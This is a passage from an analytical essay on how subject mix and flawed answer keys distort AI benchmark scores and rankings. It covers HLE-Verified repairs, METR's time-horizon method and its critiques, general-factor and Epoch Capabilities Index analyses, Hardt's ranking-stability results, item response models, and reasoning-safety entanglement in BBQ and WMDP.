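For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the revised questions. This would follow if both runs used the same questions and about a quarter of them were revised. In that case, the domain mix stayed the same and the repairs account for the whole gain.

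The revised questions were also easier than the rest. With a quarter of the test revised, Grok 4.1 Fast's scores imply an accuracy of about 43% on the revised questions and 24% on the others. A likely reason is that easy questions could pass HLE's difficulty filter if their keys were wrong. But the unrevised group probably includes uncertain questions, some of which may still have wrong keys. Models also helped with the revisions, so the new keys may favor answers that models tend to give.

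### Deleting bad questions changes the mix

Repairing a question keeps it in the test, whereas deleting it reduces its subject's share. If $d_k$ is the fraction of subdomain $k$ that the cleaners delete, its new share is

$$w'_k = \frac{w_k(1-d_k)}{\sum_j w_j(1-d_j)} .$$

Deleting the questions with wrong keys can therefore change a score both by removing the errors and by changing the mix of subjects. Suppose a test has 500 maths and 500 biology questions, and 10% of the maths keys and 30% of the biology keys are wrong. On questions with correct keys, model A gets 80% in maths and 60% in biology, while model B gets 60% in maths and 80% in biology. On questions with wrong keys, neither model's answer ever matches the key.

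| Version of the test | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With wrong keys | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| Wrong-key questions deleted | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Wrong keys repaired | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Deleting the questions with wrong answer keys leaves 450 maths and 350 biology questions, which raises the share of maths from 50% to 56%. Under the earlier formula for splitting a score change, 1.6 points of model A's rise come from the new mix and 12.7 from better measurement of its accuracy within the subjects. For model B, the new mix lowers the score by 0.7 points and better measurement raises it by 14.4.

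The two models are equally good on an even mix of maths and biology, but deleting the wrong-key questions leaves A ahead. If models never match a wrong key, deleting exactly those questions divides every score by the ceiling $C$, which is 80% here, so the ranking can't change. The wrong keys had already reduced biology's effective weight, and deletion leaves it reduced. Repairing the keys restores the original weights, as does replacing the deleted questions with sound ones from the same subject.

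Dropping the uncertain questions from HLE-Verified would change its mix much more. The second stage covered only maths, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, and computer science, so questions in engineering, the humanities and the "other" group could stay only if they passed the first stage. These three groups make up 22% of HLE. If they passed at the average rate, about 150 of their 550 questions would remain, and their share would fall to roughly 8% of the 1,811 accepted and revised questions.

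Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists the model's score on the original HLE as 45.4%, slightly below its predecessor's 45.7%. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports 54.9% on HLE-Verified and presents this as evidence of reasoning across the sciences, humanities and professional fields. The 9.5-point difference is within the range that repairs alone produced for other models. But in the announcement, Google doesn't specify which questions it used. If it used only the 1,811 accepted and revised questions, part of the difference comes from the changed mix of subjects, and the claim about the humanities may rest on about 60 questions.

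Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now classifies the original HLE as a legacy test and includes another version, HLE-Diamond, in its current index.

### Weak tests and weak models

A low score in one subject can come from wrong keys or from a model that doesn't know the subject. If the error rate $e_k$ is known and the model rarely matches wrong keys, dividing the observed accuracy by $1-e_k$ gives its accuracy on sound questions. An observed 60% corresponds to 86% in a subject with 30% wrong keys, but only 63% in a subject with 5%. Wrong keys can't be the main cause of the low early HLE scores in biology. OpenAI's o3-mini got 10% there, which even at FutureHouse's error rate implies only about 14% on the sound questions.

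As models improve, wrong keys account for a larger share of their failures. If 15% of the keys are wrong, they cause about 16% of the failures of a model that can answer 10% of the correctly keyed questions, and about 64% for a model that can answer 90% of them. This is why OpenAI found so many faulty tests among the SWE-bench Verified items that o3 kept failing. But auditing only failures misses items where a model got credit for a wrong answer, so correcting only the failed items would make the model look better than it is.

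When nobody knows a benchmark's error rate, the models' answers can show where to look for errors. Zhai and colleagues sent questions back to experts when several strong models consistently failed them. They didn't treat these failures as proof of an error, since models can share a misconception and some questions are simply hard. A model's stated confidence is another clue. On the revised questions, repairs reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 63 to 28, so much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions came from errors in the test.

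The most direct check is to repair a subject's questions and rerun the same model. On the revised questions in HLE, accuracy rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, where the original scores had been especially low. Those low scores were largely due to flawed questions or answer keys. But even after the repairs, the six models in the table still got 47% to 57% of the revised questions wrong, which the original keys can't explain.

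## How the task mix affects METR's time horizon

The scores in the earlier examples are percentages of items that a model gets right, but the evaluator METR reports a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours. This doesn't mean that the model works on its own for two hours, because models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

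Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed experts on 66 new short tasks and on tasks from two existing collections, HCAST (software, machine learning and security) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have used this trend to predict when AI will do months of work.

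### How METR calculates a horizon

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is one hour in this example.

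Each model tries each task several times, and METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR groups its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks. Each task in a family of $n$ gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of 16 tasks has four times the weight of a single unrelated task. An item average would give the family 16 times the weight of the single task, and an average over families would weight them equally. METR's weighting stops near-duplicates from dominating the result, but a topic with many families still counts for more than a topic with few.

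Unlike an average, a time horizon taken from a fitted curve can fall when a model's results improve. When METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. The 12-hour estimate therefore depends partly on which tasks of a few minutes the suite includes.

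### When topic and length go together

In an ordinary benchmark, each topic has one share of the items. In METR's suite, a topic's share can also change with task length. If $\pi_k(t)$ is topic $k$'s share of the tasks of length $t$, and $p_k(t)$ is the model's success rate on them, its overall success rate at that length is

$$P(t) = \sum_k \pi_k(t)\, p_k(t) .$$

The horizon is roughly the length at which $P(t)$ crosses 50%, so the topics that are common around that length matter most.

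Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours in machine learning and one hour in security, with $\beta = 1$ in both. If security makes up a quarter of the tasks at every length, the combined success rate crosses 50% at about 5 hours. If security makes up three quarters, the rate crosses 50% at about 1 hour 35 minutes. The task mix alone changes the model's horizon more than threefold.

The task mix can produce a time horizon even when task length has no effect on success. A model might solve 70% of machine-learning tasks and 20% of security tasks, regardless of their length. If every task under two hours is about machine learning and every longer one is about security, the model's success rate drops from 70% to 20% at two hours. It then seems to have a two-hour horizon because it is worse at security.

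Tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A suite with more of the tasks it always completed would have given it a longer horizon.

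The same entanglement makes it hard to explain why success falls as tasks get longer. Some researchers have suggested that a model runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Later analyses found that the risk seems to decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that curves of success against task length can't establish this decline, because a mixture of tasks with different but constant risks would produce the same pattern.

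Human time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models barely increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could level off in that range because the kinds of task change with length, or because of other differences between people and models.

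### The 14-task critique

In December 2025 a LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that the year's results were based on few tasks. The best models had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and only 14 tasks in METR's suite were in that range. HCAST's documentation gives each task's topic. It doesn't show exactly which 14 METR used, but most HCAST tasks of about that length are machine-learning tasks or security contests, in which participants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

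With so few tasks, a single success can noticeably change the horizon. If the horizon depended on only 14 tasks and $\beta$ were 1, solving eight instead of seven would lengthen it by a third. METR's fit uses the whole suite, so the real effect is probably smaller.

A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on security contests and machine-learning problems. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing this to look good on METR's chart. Companies have other reasons to work on these skills, and OpenAI had openly targeted them for its Codex coding models. If companies concentrate on the topics in the suite, horizons will grow faster than ability on other work.

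A developer's caution about a topic could lower a model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, but METR put its horizon at just under an hour because the model solved none of the tasks between two and four hours. There were only six of these, mostly security contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model in security skills because they can be misused. If this guess is right, a safety decision about one topic made the model look worse at long tasks in general.

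The post also questions whether the horizon adds much information beyond plain accuracy. Its author calculated horizons from each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, with a fixed slope, and got the same exponential trend. The author suspected that the logistic curve made this trend almost inevitable.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

In the comments, a co-author of the original METR paper disagreed with some of the claims but ranked the limited number and distribution of tasks among the top reasons people overrate or misread time horizons. In a January 2026 METR note, a main author of the paper wrote that the suite's size was originally adequate but had become increasingly a problem, because there were too few tasks longer than two hours to test new models. The author also acknowledged possible selection bias, since METR mostly builds tasks that models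 can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, so automatically graded tasks tend to overestimate performance on real work.

METR staff disputed that the exponential trend comes from the logistic curve. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the curve with a straight line in the logarithm of task length, and the trend was still exponential. Another commenter estimated success rates only from tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall shape, and found a similar trend with wider error bars. The post's author then gave less weight to the objection about the curve, but still considered the match between METR's topics and the companies' priorities a serious problem.

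The METR employee attributed the exponential trend to two facts. Task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' overall accuracy has risen at a fairly steady rate. If the lengths run evenly from $t_{\min}$ to $t_{\max}$ on that scale, and a model's accuracy is $a$, its horizon is approximately

$$h \approx t_{\min}\left(\frac{t_{\max}}{t_{\min}}\right)^{a} .$$

If $a$ rises steadily, $h$ then grows exponentially, whichever curve METR fits. But $a$ may not rise steadily. As another commenter objected, the trend depends on when models solve additional tasks, and a year without progress would have broken it.

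Under the same formula, small differences in accuracy produce large differences in horizon. If task lengths range from one second to 20 hours, a five-point gain in accuracy multiplies the horizon by about 1.75. Real results are similar. According to one commenter, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% overall and GPT-5 about 70%, and Opus 4.5 had twice the horizon. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, changing the subject mix moved the average model's score by 3.4 points. Under the formula, a change of that size would multiply or divide the horizon by almost 1.5.

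The replies are convincing on the shape of the curve, but they don't settle the question about topics. Models' horizons could be growing exponentially on software, security and machine-learning tasks while growing more slowly on other work. Models' advantage on these topics affects the trend only if it changes over time. If companies' training priorities double every model's horizon, the doubling time stays the same, but if that advantage grows from nothing to a factor of two within a year, it adds one doubling to that year's measured progress.

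### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only 5 of these and used estimates for the rest. METR also changed the software that runs the tests. Three models had almost the same horizons on the new suite with the old and new software, so most of the changes below come from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

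| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' time horizons fell on the new task suite and newer models' rose, which makes progress look faster. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the original suite and 61-fold on the new one. The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and wrote that the update had shown the importance of defining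 which tasks it wants to measure.

The trend since 2019 was almost unchanged, with a doubling time of 196 days for both suites. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because METR reused the old estimates for models before GPT-4.

The doubling time seems less sensitive to errors in the human timings. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain time estimates. Including the failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. These variations changed the assumed task lengths but kept the same topics, so they don't address the critique of the task mix.

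### Public and private tasks

In a note from March 2026, METR called the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty in its results. It has only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so the types of task that happen to be common at a certain length have a lot of influence on the estimate. METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions, reflect how much the estimate would vary with other tasks of the same general kind, but not how much it would change with a different kind of work.

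The note also tests whether public tasks inflate the results. About 15% of the suite is public, and models could have seen those tasks in training. Without them, most models' 50% horizons change by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

That looks like a sign of contamination, but removing the public tasks also changes the mix. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so the private suite contains none of them. Almost all of Opus 4.6's unusual advantage comes from these tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5's average success rate was 25% and Opus 4.6's was more than 95%, a difference equivalent to solving about three more tasks.

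Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. RE-Bench tasks ask a model to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 also did very well on other tasks of this kind. METR therefore considers the high scores legitimate and suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. This explanation is plausible, though it relies partly on Anthropic's word. If it is correct, 12 hours and 7 hours are both valid estimates for the same model, with and without a few long optimisation tasks.

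### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has applied the same method to other domains. According to its January 2026 note, horizons in maths are similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. In the same note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR also found exponential growth in the other domains it studied, so the domain affects the length of the horizon more clearly than it affects whether the horizon grows rapidly.

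Such large gaps make a combined horizon hard to interpret. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours for software and 12 minutes for visual computer use. A suite with equal shares of both at every length would give it a horizon of about 1 hour 25 minutes, if the two success curves have the same slope. That figure would be far too low for someone who wants the model to write software and far too high for someone who wants it to fill in forms on a screen.

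More recent results also show weak performance on computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer-use tasks with human time estimates. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take 163 minutes or longer. Because it was well below 50% even on the shortest group, its horizon on these tasks is probably much less than 45 minutes. The grading is strict, giving a model credit only if it meets every requirement of a task.

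Other benchmarks give different time horizons but similar growth rates. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from models' performance on several benchmarks instead of timing people, put the frontier horizon at about two hours in late 2025, with a doubling time of about six months. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than five hours. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, horizons in early 2026 were almost four times METR's and doubled about every five months. Part of that gap arises because *WeirdML Time Horizons* assumes a typical AI researcher working without AI help, whereas METR let people use AI on the RE-Bench tasks, which makes the human times shorter.

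A time horizon may mean little for some collections of tasks. OpenAI found that a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, didn't depend on how much a job paid, a result METR doesn't explain in its note. Pay should roughly reflect hours of work, and if success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, there is no particular length at which it reaches 50%.

Horizons for everyday work inside AI companies also seem much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's results are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because the METR estimates are extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured directly, and some real assignments may be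 impossible for anyone. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner and better specified than most paid work.

### The latest measurements

By early 2026 the best models were close to the upper limit of what Time Horizon 1.1 could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the suite had no task longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

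On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

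METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, and the results were much weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with checkable results, and a suite with a larger share of judgment tasks would probably give a shorter horizon.

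Adding enough long tasks to balance the topics would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If those 50 tasks were split equally among five topics, each would have only ten.

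## How strongly performance on different subjects moves together

The main reply to worries about the domain mix is that models that are better at one subject are better at all of them. If that were true, changing each subject's share of the benchmark would change the models' scores but not their ranking, and paying specialists to balance the topics would be pointless.

The reply needs very strong correlations to hold for most pairs of models. Suppose models' scores in two subjects have a correlation of $r$ and follow a joint normal distribution. The chance that two randomly chosen models rank in opposite orders in the two subjects is then

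$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi} .$$

By this calculation, 14% of pairs reverse order between two subjects when the correlation is 0.9, 20% when it is 0.8 and 30% when it is 0.6. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 29.5% of pairs ranked one way in science and the other way in art and sports, about what a correlation of 0.6 would produce.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain this. AI models show a similar pattern. A single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for most of the variation in their scores across benchmarks.

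Researchers often look for it with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If all $K$ benchmarks have the same correlation $r$ with one another, this first component captures a share of

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K} .$$

Twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 would give 82%. Four uncorrelated benchmarks would still give 25%, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks.

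Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component captures about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is much like an average of the benchmarks.

Studies of smaller collections found larger shares. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on 12 benchmarks, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variation. Xie and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.916 between MMLU subjects. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites earlier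 studies that found mean correlations of only 0.56 and 0.73 between separate tests.

These figures support the reply, but several things other than a shared ability can raise them. One is that later models tend to be better at everything. Zhu found that release date alone predicts about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to about 60%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing between models released in the same month.

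*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models on 88 benchmarks. Scores correlated strongly across almost all the benchmarks, but the pattern depended more on question format, such as multiple-choice or true-or-false, than on the ability being tested. As an alternative to comparing scores directly, the study identified passages of ordinary text whose predictability to a model forecasts its score on a benchmark. By this measure, the average correlation was 0.285 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.087 between different kinds. Noise may partly explain these low values, since the method picks a few dozen words from an enormous collection using only 32 models.

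The general factor also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component, at least seven test maths or programming, so "general capability" in this analysis leans towards those fields. A collection with more law and literature might produce a somewhat different ranking.

### What the general factor leaves out

Even when a general factor dominates, models can still differ widely in particular subjects. Suppose models' scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the general factor accounts for 80% of the variance. The remaining 20% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points, so two models with the same general ability would typically differ by about 13 points in any one subject. Some of that difference would be measurement noise, but the rest would reflect real strengths and weaknesses.

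In Epoch AI's data, the second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its largest positive weights were on tests of long tasks or computer use, and its largest negative weights were on visual tests and the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

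The pattern concerns models from 2024 and 2025, so it may not describe current ones, but it shows how a developer's priorities can affect a ranking. If a Claude model and an OpenAI model had equal general capability, a suite with more computer-use tasks would have favoured the Claude model, and one with more advanced maths would have favoured the OpenAI model.

Zhu tested whether such smaller dimensions contain useful information by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. On four benchmarks of professional and computer-based work, three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one, reducing the squared error by 3.7% of a benchmark's variance. Three factors also did better on the other eight benchmarks. This advantage appeared with linear prediction methods, which worked best, but with methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted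 better than three. The results are modest evidence that the smaller dimensions contain real information that the general factor misses.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number even when models have taken different benchmarks. It assumes that model $m$ gets a score on benchmark $b$ of

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from METR's success curve. The model's capability is $C_m$ and the benchmark's difficulty is $D_b$, while $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, putting easy and hard benchmarks on one scale makes it possible to follow progress for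 longer than any single benchmark would allow.

The formula expresses the reply mathematically. If it held exactly, a model with a higher $C_m$ would score higher on every benchmark, and no mix could reverse the order of two models. Real models deviate from it, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to measure how far. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculates the model's capability from its scores in one domain, such as maths or software engineering. A model with a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but does worse than that model on other benchmarks.

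The general number therefore still depends on how many benchmarks come from each domain. Suppose a model performs at level 160 on maths benchmarks and 140 on all others. If the benchmarks are equally informative, fitting the formula by least squares gives a capability close to the model's average level across benchmarks. That average is 155 if six of eight benchmarks are about maths, and 145 if only two are. The 10-point difference is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

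The domain versions can show that a model is unusually good at maths for its general level, but not whether maths has improved faster than software engineering, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. Domain scores can also be noisy, since they may be based on only two benchmarks. The general index contains almost no security tests, so the cybersecurity version needed 34 extra benchmarks.

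### Hardt's case for trusting rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the most reliable thing benchmarks produce. He points out that models' accuracies often change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but their order usually stays the same. For example, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data meant to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

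Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models, for two reasons. First, the image models were trained on the same data, but language models are trained on different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Second, language benchmarks combine many tasks, and the combined ranking can be unstable. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

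The evidence on combined tasks comes from Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote on the models. Some benchmarks rank models by win rate, meaning how often a model beats another on a task. Adding a model can then change the order of the others, as in this example with nine tasks:

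| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order after adding model D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie, with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. After D joins, B has 19 wins out of 27 and A has only 16, although each task still ranks A, B and C as it did before. B gains more because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on six. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, implies that any method of combining rankings that always avoids this problem must give up something else, such as respecting a unanimous preference or preventing one task from deciding everything.

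Averaging scores avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the weights. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt studied the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. Like wrong answer keys, this shrinks the gaps between models on that task and so lowers its effective weight. They call the change irrelevant because the models keep the same order on each task. But lowering a task's weight also changes the domain mix, so their results show how far the mix can alter a ranking.

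They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much its tasks disagree about the order of the models. With $n$ tasks, $m$ models and $R_i$ as the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all tasks, diversity is

$$1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{n^2(m^3-m)} .$$

The measure of disagreement between tasks is 0 if all tasks rank the models in the same order and close to 1 if the orders are unrelated. An algorithm searched for the weights that would change the overall ranking most. The table gives results for GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older language tests, and for OpenLLM, a leaderboard that combined six tests of science, maths, common sense and other subjects.

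| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Across the benchmarks tested, diversity, meaning how much a benchmark's tasks disagree in ranking models, had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that could change order. If all the tasks agree, the overall ranking is stable, but any one of them would be enough to produce it. The argument that the mix matters little is therefore strongest for benchmarks that hardly need several subjects.

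These are worst cases, because the algorithm could make one task count at least 100 times as much as another. Even when no task's weight could fall by more than half, 13% of pairs of OpenLLM models changed order, and one of the 100 models moved about 45 places.

The OpenLLM result also shows a limit of the general factor, since scores on different subjects can move together across all models but hardly at all among the top ones, whose order readers care about most. A diversity of 0.82 over six tasks implies an average rank correlation between tasks of only about 0.02, compared with 0.82 for GLUE. Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 models out of thousands. Models picked by their average have similar totals, so one that is stronger on one task is usually weaker on another. Many of these models were also small variants made by hobbyists, which adds noise.

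### Item response models in one and several dimensions

Statisticians can test for separate abilities more directly with individual answers. In a common item response model, the chance that a test-taker with ability $\theta$ answers item $i$ correctly is

$$P = \sigma(a_i\theta - b_i) .$$

Here $b_i$ sets how hard the item is. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and an item with $a_i = 0$ provides no information about ability. The ECI formula has the same form, with whole benchmarks in place of items.

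With several abilities, $\theta$ and $a_i$ become lists of numbers, and the model multiplies them term by term:

$$P = \sigma(a_i\cdot\theta - b_i) = \sigma(a_{i1}\theta_1 + \dots + a_{id}\theta_d - b_i) .$$

Suppose a chemistry question needs some calculation, so its discriminations are 1.5 for chemistry and 0.5 for maths, and $b_i = 2$. An AI model with a chemistry ability of 2 and a maths ability of 0 has a 73% chance of answering correctly. With the two abilities swapped, the chance is 27%. A statistical model with only one ability dimension can't represent this difference.

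When researchers fit one dimension to a pool of items from many subjects, the largest subject tends to define it. This is because the best-fitting dimension is the one that predicts the most answers, and most answers come from that subject. The estimated ability then depends on a weighted count of right answers, $\sum_i a_i x_i$, where $a_i$ is the item's weight and $x_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Items whose results correlate weakly with those on the dominant subject get a low weight.

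Fitting an item response model can exaggerate the original mix. Suppose a test has 900 maths and 100 law questions, and any two questions on the same subject have a correlation of 0.2. Averaging over all questions gives law a weight of 10%. The first principal component, a simple stand-in for the item response fit, gives law no weight if maths and law ability are unrelated, and about 6% if they have a correlation of 0.5.

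Xie and colleagues divide each MMLU subject's influence on the fit by its number of questions so that large subjects don't dominate. Even so, fitting all 56 subjects on one dimension ranked 4,272 models noticeably differently from their own method, which allows subjects to differ. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.938, but 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank went from 234 to 1,399. The one-dimensional fit also treated 30% of the questions as uninformative, compared with 20% under their method.

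Model rankings on most subjects were close to the overall ranking. The professional psychology ranking matched it almost perfectly, although the method pulls subject rankings towards the overall one. Rankings on quantitative subjects differed most, and college mathematics had a rank correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.44. Part of this difference may be noise, since college mathematics has few questions and most of the models were small and did badly at maths. About 98% of the models were community variants of a few base models, so the results may not hold for the leading systems.

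### The mix inside safety benchmarks

The reply fails most clearly on safety benchmarks. On 1 September 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research organisation, introduced *BenchMIRT*, a method that fits item response models with several dimensions to benchmark results. Ai2 applied it to answers from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six testing general reasoning and ten testing safety. Ai2 did not give the method these categories, but it found two main dimensions that matched them, and repeated runs gave the same two.

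Scores on some benchmarks usually counted as safety tests were more closely tied to reasoning ability. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model needs to keep track of the two people as well as avoid assumptions about age. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or break into computers, and counts a refusal or wrong answer as safe. Models with stronger reasoning tended to get worse safety scores on it because they knew more.

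An average of such tests can therefore change even when the model's safety doesn't. If better reasoning raises a model's BBQ score by ten points and lowers its WMDP score by ten, a safety average with more BBQ items goes up and one with more WMDP items goes down, even if the model's willingness to help with harmful requests hasn't changed.

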